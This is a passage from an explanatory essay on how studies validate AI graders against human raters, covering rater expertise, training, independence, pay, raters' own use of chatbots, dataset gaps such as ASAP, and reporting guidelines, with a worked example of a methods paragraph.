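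Medicine has ambiguous cases as well. In OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), physicians wrote criteria for good answers to health questions, such as whether an answer should recommend emergency care. Physicians often disagreed about whether the same answer met a criterion. The AI grader, GPT-4.1, matched physicians' judgements about as well as a typical physician did. This supports using it for this kind of grading, but matching the usual judgement does not resolve doctors' uncertainty about whether an answer was cautious enough.

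Experts face an even harder task when they judge research that nobody has done yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could choose between AI safety research proposals as experts do. On 92 pairs of proposals, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, that result is compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 69%, so the model may be little better than chance.

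The human figure matters as much as the model's. If people match only 77% of the labels, an AI grader that matched 80% would be doing very well, and one that matched 95% might have learned the particular tastes of the experts who provided them. Experts can recognise a flawed method or a proposal that repeats old work. When they judge which sound proposal will be more useful, they are making a prediction, and only the results of the research could show how good they are at such predictions.

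### When users' own preferences are what matters

Ordinary users are the right raters for some questions. A dietitian knows whether a meal plan will lower someone's cholesterol, but not how much that person would mind giving up cheese. A user can say whether an explanation was easy to follow, whether the tone was patronising or which of two birthday poems is funnier. Their lack of expertise doesn't count against their judgement here, because the ratings are meant to measure their own preferences.

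Many answers raise both kinds of question. One way to separate them is to ask whether the rater would still prefer an answer after learning what an expert knows. The person who liked the friendly warfarin answer would almost certainly change their mind on hearing about the risk of bleeding, so their first rating was a mistake about safety. Someone else may still prefer a short explanation after a teacher describes the advantages of a longer one, and that is a preference the teacher has no authority to correct.

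The question "Which answer is better?" leaves each rater to decide how much accuracy and style should count, so two groups may disagree even if they see the same strengths and weaknesses. A study can instead ask experts whether an answer is accurate and safe, and ask users whether it is clear and pleasant to read.

However, user ratings are not necessarily good measures of what users want. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no real opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot based on how the question was asked. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from human feedback data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

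This does not prove that the remaining ratings were closer to the truth. Some of the people removed may have been careless, but others may have had mixed feelings about difficult questions, and leaving them out changes whose views are counted. Asking the same people again after a few weeks, with the question worded differently, would help show which answers were stable.

Validity also depends on whether the raters are the people whose preferences the study is meant to measure. Chi and colleagues' lay raters judged replies to strangers' problems. Someone who had written one of those posts and was still upset might have rated the replies quite differently.

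## What studies leave out about their raters, and what that hides

To interpret an AI grader's agreement with human raters, a reader has to know who the raters were and how they worked. Suppose researchers write that "two experts scored the answers" and that the AI grader agreed with them 85% of the time. The experts might be two cardiologists who passed an accuracy test and scored every answer separately. Or they might be two of the researchers, who split the answers between them and discussed the hard ones. The 85% would be much better evidence that the AI grades well in the first case, but the researchers could describe both cases with the same sentence.

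### Who the raters were

Subject knowledge matters most when good prose can hide a mistake, as in the warfarin example. If a study doesn't describe its raters' subject knowledge, readers cannot tell whether a high agreement rate extends to factual errors or only to features that anyone would notice. A job title may be too broad to help, since a "physician" could be a dermatologist assessing advice on heart failure. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) cites research on social media posts in which people familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with graduate students who were not. Describing the students only as educated annotators would have hidden this difference in knowledge.

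A rater's experience affects the standard they apply. A tutor who has read only essays by applicants to selective universities may rate an average school essay as poor. If the AI grader gives that essay a higher mark, readers need to know the tutor's background before they call the AI grader lenient.

A study that describes its raters' experience can reveal differences that an overall figure would hide. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors*, Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) had three junior reviewers, one mid-level reviewer, one senior reviewer, ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro check 17 rheumatology articles against a reporting checklist. Overall agreement, with the articles' own authors included, was 85%. But both models had fairly low agreement with the junior reviewers on whether an article explained how it dealt with patients who dropped out, and Gemini's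 agreement with the senior reviewer on this item was worse than chance. Bilgin and colleagues suggest that the models look for an explicit statement, whereas an experienced reader can work out the answer from a table or flowchart.

The study had only one senior reviewer and 17 articles, so this difference may reflect one person's habits rather than seniority. Readers can allow for that weakness, but they could not have done so if the researchers had written only that "five reviewers" took part.

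Unless a study describes how its raters were trained, readers cannot tell whether the raters and the AI grader applied the same scoring guide. Reporting that all raters completed training shows only that they attended. A certification test is evidence of accuracy, but its value depends on the pass mark and on how many people failed, as Attali's study of newly trained raters showed. ETS therefore advises test providers to record the pass criteria, the results, and what happened to raters who did not pass.

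### How the raters worked

"Ten clinicians rated 500 answers" could mean that each clinician rated 50 answers or that each rated all 500. If one clinician's ratings have a reliability of .45, the benchmark has a reliability of .45 in the first case and .89 in the second. An AI grader with a true correlation of .80 would then show an observed correlation of .54 in the first case and .76 in the second. Readers who know only the total number of raters cannot tell whether a low correlation reflects a mediocre AI grader or an unreliable benchmark.

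How researchers assign items to raters also matters. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students each scored all 150 items on three scales, so no item could get a low average just because it went to severe raters. The researchers also recorded the students' gender (six women and six men), which let them compare the AI graders' agreement with each group. Researchers who record raters' subject knowledge can likewise compare AI graders' agreement with specialists and with non-specialists.

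Agreement between two raters is evidence of reliability only if they worked separately. Suppose two raters' marks would correlate at .50 if neither saw the other's. If the second rater copies the first one's mark on a random half of the essays, the correlation rises to .75. Someone who took .75 as the raters' reliability would blame the AI grader for disagreement caused by the raters' own errors. Raters who have seen the AI grader's marks cause a similar problem, as in the experiment with trainee teachers and experienced English teachers.

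If a study reports how much time raters had and how they were paid, readers can better judge whether a rater who missed an error lacked the ability to find it or the opportunity. If a project pays 60p per chatbot answer rated, a rater who skims each answer in two minutes earns £18 an hour, while one who spends six minutes checking the facts earns £6. If these raters miss many factual errors, their ratings are little evidence of what they could have found at an hourly rate. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment knew the language but had only ten minutes for each program.

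When raters disagree, researchers may average the marks, take the majority mark, have the raters discuss the essay or ask a senior colleague to decide. Suppose three raters give an essay 2, 2 and 5 out of 6. The average is 3 and the majority mark is 2. A senior examiner might settle on 5 after seeing that only the third rater had followed the argument. An AI grader that gave the essay a 5 would be two marks above the average, three above the majority mark and in exact agreement with the senior examiner.

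Researchers may also drop disputed cases, which can make an AI grader look much better. Suppose raters agree on 70 of 100 answers, and the AI grader matches their verdict on 63 of those. A senior rater decides the other 30, and the AI grader matches 15 of those decisions. Its agreement rate is 78% on all the answers but 90% if the researchers leave out the disputed ones. Readers who see only the 90% might expect the same performance on new work, which will include difficult cases.

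Agreement among the raters also shows where a poor result comes from. ETS gives figures for two questions in its invented social studies exam:

| QWK | Question 1 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Between human raters | .85 | .53 |
| Between automated and human scores | .50 | .56 |

People agreed well with one another on question 1 (top row), so the automated system is probably at fault for the weak result there. On question 4 they agreed no better with one another than with the system, so the question, the scoring guide or the raters' training may need attention. The bottom row alone hides this difference, because the automated scores look similarly weak on both questions. PRMSE, which allows for the raters' random errors, was only .28 for question 1 and .59 for question 4.

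### Raters who use AI themselves

Raters paid per item can save time by using a language model to choose marks. If many do this, the study partly compares an AI grader with other AI graders while describing the benchmark as human.

The best-known evidence comes from a writing task. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a classifier they trained to recognise AI-written summaries, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. In a later study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used one when given no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use a language model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the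 share by about half.

These figures may not apply to rating. Choosing a number takes less effort than writing a summary, so raters may have less reason to use a language model, but using one also spares them from reading a long essay. Model use is also harder to detect in ratings, because a mark of 4 contains no wording that might reveal it. Attention checks, simple questions meant to catch careless participants, may no longer help much. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of them.

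Even a moderate amount of copying can reverse a study's conclusion. Suppose two human raters' marks correlate at .50 and the AI grader's marks correlate at .42 with each rater's. Each rater then copies the AI grader's mark on a random 30% of the essays. If all the marks have the same average and spread, the correlations change as follows:

| Correlation | No copying | Each rater copies 30% of marks |
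|---|---|---|
| Between the two raters | .50 | .51 |
| Between the AI grader and each rater | .42 | .59 |

The AI grader now appears to agree with the raters better than they agree with each other, although it has not improved. The usual reliability check would not detect this, because the raters' agreement with each other has barely changed. If the raters had consulted a different model, the AI grader's apparent agreement would probably have risen less, depending on how similar the two models' marks were.

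Not all AI use spoils a rating. A nurse may score an answer more accurately after using a chatbot to find the official guidance on a drug and reading that guidance. Readers therefore need to know whether the project had a rule about AI use, what raters could use AI for, and whether anyone supervised them.

### What reviewers of the literature have counted

Concern about poor descriptions of raters is older than AI graders. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft et al., 2020) examined 165 papers in which people had rated computer-generated language, and found more than 200 different terms for the qualities they rated, often without clear definitions. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger et al., 2020) checked whether machine-learning papers that classified Twitter posts described the people who had labelled the training data, including their qualifications, training, independence,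 agreement and pay. It found that practice varied widely.

Belz and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, asked whether another team could repeat the human evaluations in recent language research. They estimated that about 5% were repeatable from public information alone, and about 20% with help from the original researchers. In many of the additional cases, then, the researchers had the details but left them out of the published paper.

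Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) screened 11,727 records published up to January 2026 for *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* and found 49 studies of AI graders in medicine that met their criteria.

| Human evaluators in the study | Number of studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 26.5% |
| 1–4 | 21 | 42.9% |
| 5–19 | 10 | 20.4% |
| 20 or more | 5 | 10.2% |

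The median number of evaluators was two across all the studies and three among those that had any. Three evaluators give a more reliable benchmark if they all rate every answer than if they divide the answers among themselves. The counts in the table do not show which design a study used or whether each evaluator knew the relevant branch of medicine.

The 13 studies without human evaluators are harder to defend, though some may have used existing reference answers. In 27 of the 49 studies, all the AI graders were GPT models. Li and colleagues warn that an AI grader from the same family as the model it assesses may lack the same knowledge and so miss the model's errors. Without a qualified person or a sound answer key, high scores from such a grader could mean either that the answers are good or that both models lack the same knowledge.

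The evidence on essays is larger but includes even less information about the raters. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* reviews 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. QWK ranged from −.10 to .97. After setting aside the extremes, the reviewers found that most QWK and correlation values lay between .30 and .80. They did not average the results, because some studies reported only their best result and others reported dozens.

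The tables in this synthesis classify the studies by the first author's country and academic discipline, the pupils' level of education, the language of the essays and the type of scoring guide, but not by the human raters' knowledge, experience or training. The reviewers do note that many studies gave too little evidence of how reliable the human marks were, and that low agreement between AI and human marks could therefore reflect poor AI grading or poor human marking.

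Differences in reliability could plausibly explain a good part of the range from .30 to .80. In the example of the ten clinicians, reliability alone moved an AI grader's observed correlation from .54 to .76, almost half of that range. Prompts matter too. In one of the 65 studies, adding example essays to the instructions raised ChatGPT's kappa from .14 to .53. To separate the effects of prompts from those of raters, reviewers would need to record the raters' backgrounds and reliability, but many of the original studies may not report enough information.

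*Can ChatGPT Replace the Teacher in Assessment?* (2026), a broader review of AI grading that covers 42 studies, has a similar gap. It counts 11 cases in which AI graders did worse than people and 12 in which they did about as well. Its five research questions cover topics such as the subject, the AI model, the instructions and the type of task, but not who the human graders were. Matching a first-time student marker is a much smaller achievement than matching an experienced examiner, so the 12 favourable cases are hard to interpret together. The reviewers call for common reporting standards and better samples.

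### How one dataset's gaps spread

Many studies take their human marks from an existing dataset. One of the most widely used comes from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a competition for essay-scoring software that the Hewlett Foundation (2012) sponsored. The essays came from American state tests, and human readers had already scored them. The foundation described the competition as a test of whether software could grade written answers as well as "expert graders".

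That phrase could refer to practising English teachers, career scorers, or graduates who had trained for a few days and passed a test. The experiments with English markers suggest that any of these groups might have graded well, but that the groups might have differed on particular tasks.

The public files contain two human scores for most essays, along with a final score, so researchers can calculate how well the two scores agree, which is more than many datasets allow. But the files label the scores only as the first and second rater's. Researchers cannot tell which essays the same person scored, so they cannot use the many-facet Rasch model to correct for each rater's severity. The rule for turning two scores into a final one also varies between sets of essays, so a study that combines the sets uses more than one kind of benchmark.

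Every study that uses the dataset without adding new ratings has these same gaps. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* reports that 14 of the 29 studies in an earlier review used ASAP. If the original scorers gave too much credit for length, AI graders that did the same would score better in all 14 studies. Agreement among those studies would then offer little reassurance, because their results all depend on the same scores.

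The synthesis of 65 studies also found that agreement tended to be higher on standard datasets such as ASAP than on smaller sets of classroom essays. The state scorers may have been more consistent than classroom teachers. The ASAP essays have also been public for years, so language models may have been trained on them, and perhaps on their scores. Knowing more about both groups of scorers would help researchers judge how much of the difference comes from the human marks.

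Adding ratings to an old dataset can help, but readers then need to know about the new raters too. Mathias and Bhattacharyya, in *ASAP++*, added scores for qualities such as content, organisation and word choice, with an annotator scoring each essay. A study that takes its overall marks from ASAP and its organisation marks from ASAP++ relies on two groups of raters. Agreement among the state scorers on overall quality does not show that a second annotator would have given the same mark for organisation.

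### What existing guidance covers

Researchers have plenty of guidance on how to describe their raters properly. The joint American *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014) cover expert judges and raters whose opinions are part of the evidence for a test. Kottner and colleagues published the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) in 2011, mainly for health research. Shimorina and Belz's Human Evaluation Datasheet (2022) is a form that language researchers fill in for each experiment. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) is a checklist for studies of language models in healthcare. *LLJ Cards* is the only one of these written specifically for AI graders.

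| Guidance | What researchers should report about human raters |
|---|---|
| *Standards* | How they chose the raters; qualifications and experience; training and instructions; whether the raters worked independently; agreement |
| GRRAS | Number of raters; training and experience; independence; agreement, with its margin of uncertainty |
| ETS | Hiring requirements; training; qualifying tests and their results; monitoring; number of double-marked responses; agreement |
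| Human Evaluation Datasheet | Number of raters; whether they were experts, received payment or knew the researchers; recruitment; training |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Number of annotators; background and experience; share of the data that more than one person labelled; agreement |
| *LLJ Cards* | Background of the people who use the AI grader, but no question about the qualifications of the human raters |

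The gap in *LLJ Cards* is surprising because Chehbouni and colleagues criticise studies for leaving out annotators' demographics. Their 45 questions cover the AI grader's model version, instructions, cost and possible harms in detail. Two are about how the researchers evaluated the AI grader and whether they assessed the validity of its scores. A careful team might describe its human raters in those answers, but another could answer the first with only "correlation with expert ratings" and not say who the experts were.

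The *Standards*, GRRAS and the ETS manual don't cover whether raters used a chatbot. All three appeared before ChatGPT, when few researchers had reason to ask.

A checklist also helps only if researchers complete it and readers can see the answers. Bilgin and colleagues screened 189 articles and found just 17 with a complete and accessible copy of the checklist they were studying. The articles' own authors tended to agree with the junior reviewers about whether an article had described its sensitivity analyses, which test how far a result depends on the researchers' choices. The AI models were closer to the senior reviewer. Authors may believe they have reported something that an experienced reader cannot find. When a study describes its raters, a sentence such as "three nurses with at least six years in asthma clinics" is more useful than a tick beside "rater expertise".

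### Missing information is not evidence of bad ratings

Researchers may leave out details about their raters because a journal has a word limit, a testing company keeps the details confidential, or the ratings came from an older dataset. The people who marked the Brazilian practice essays may have been excellent, and the single moderated marks at the British universities may have been accurate. Leaving out these details gives readers no reason to reject the ratings, but it does leave them without a reason to rely on them.

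A paper that doesn't report its raters' qualifications may deserve slight suspicion, since a team that paid for certified examiners would probably mention it. But Belz and colleagues found that authors could often supply missing details, which suggests that incomplete reports are common even when the information exists. It makes more sense to ask the researchers, or to have raters with known qualifications rescore a sample, than to assume the original raters were unqualified.

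An invented example shows how much a few sentences can change. This is the short version of a methods paragraph:

> Experts rated the safety of 200 chatbot answers about asthma inhalers on a scale from 1 to 5. The AI grader's scores correlated with the experts' scores at .74. We conclude that the AI grader can replace expert review.

A reader can conclude that the AI grader's scores tended to rise and fall with those of people the researchers considered experts. The paragraph does not show whether those people could recognise dangerous advice, whether they agreed with one another, or whether another expert would have done better or worse than .74. The claim about replacing expert review might be true, but the paragraph does not support it.

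This is the same study with the details added:

> Three respiratory nurses, each with at least six years in asthma clinics, scored 200 chatbot answers about inhalers for safety, from 1 to 5. To select them, we gave four nurses a two-hour session on the scoring guide and then had them score 20 answers for which two consultants had agreed marks. We required 16 exact matches, and three nurses passed. Each nurse scored all 200 answers alone, in a supervised room without access to AI tools. We paid them £30 an hour and set no time limit; they took about four minutes per answer. We averaged their scores and kept every answer on which they disagreed. The nurses' scores correlated .70 with one another on average. The AI grader's scores correlated .74 with the nurses' average and, on average, .66 with each nurse's scores.

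Now the reader can conclude that the benchmark reflects the judgement of people who knew the subject, understood the guide and had time to think. The reader can also see that the .74 compares the AI grader with the average of three people's scores. Against one nurse at a time, the AI grader reached .66, slightly below the nurses' .70 with one another. On these answers, it agreed with a nurse almost as closely as another nurse did, a more modest result than a reader would take from the short version.

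Even the full version leaves some questions open, but its readers know which further checks to ask for. A correlation would not show whether the AI grader scored every answer one point too high, and a pharmacist might have noticed drug interactions that all three nurses missed.

The short paragraph could equally describe a much less reassuring study, in which the "experts" were three of the chatbot's developers, who spent 20 seconds on each answer and could see the AI grader's score.
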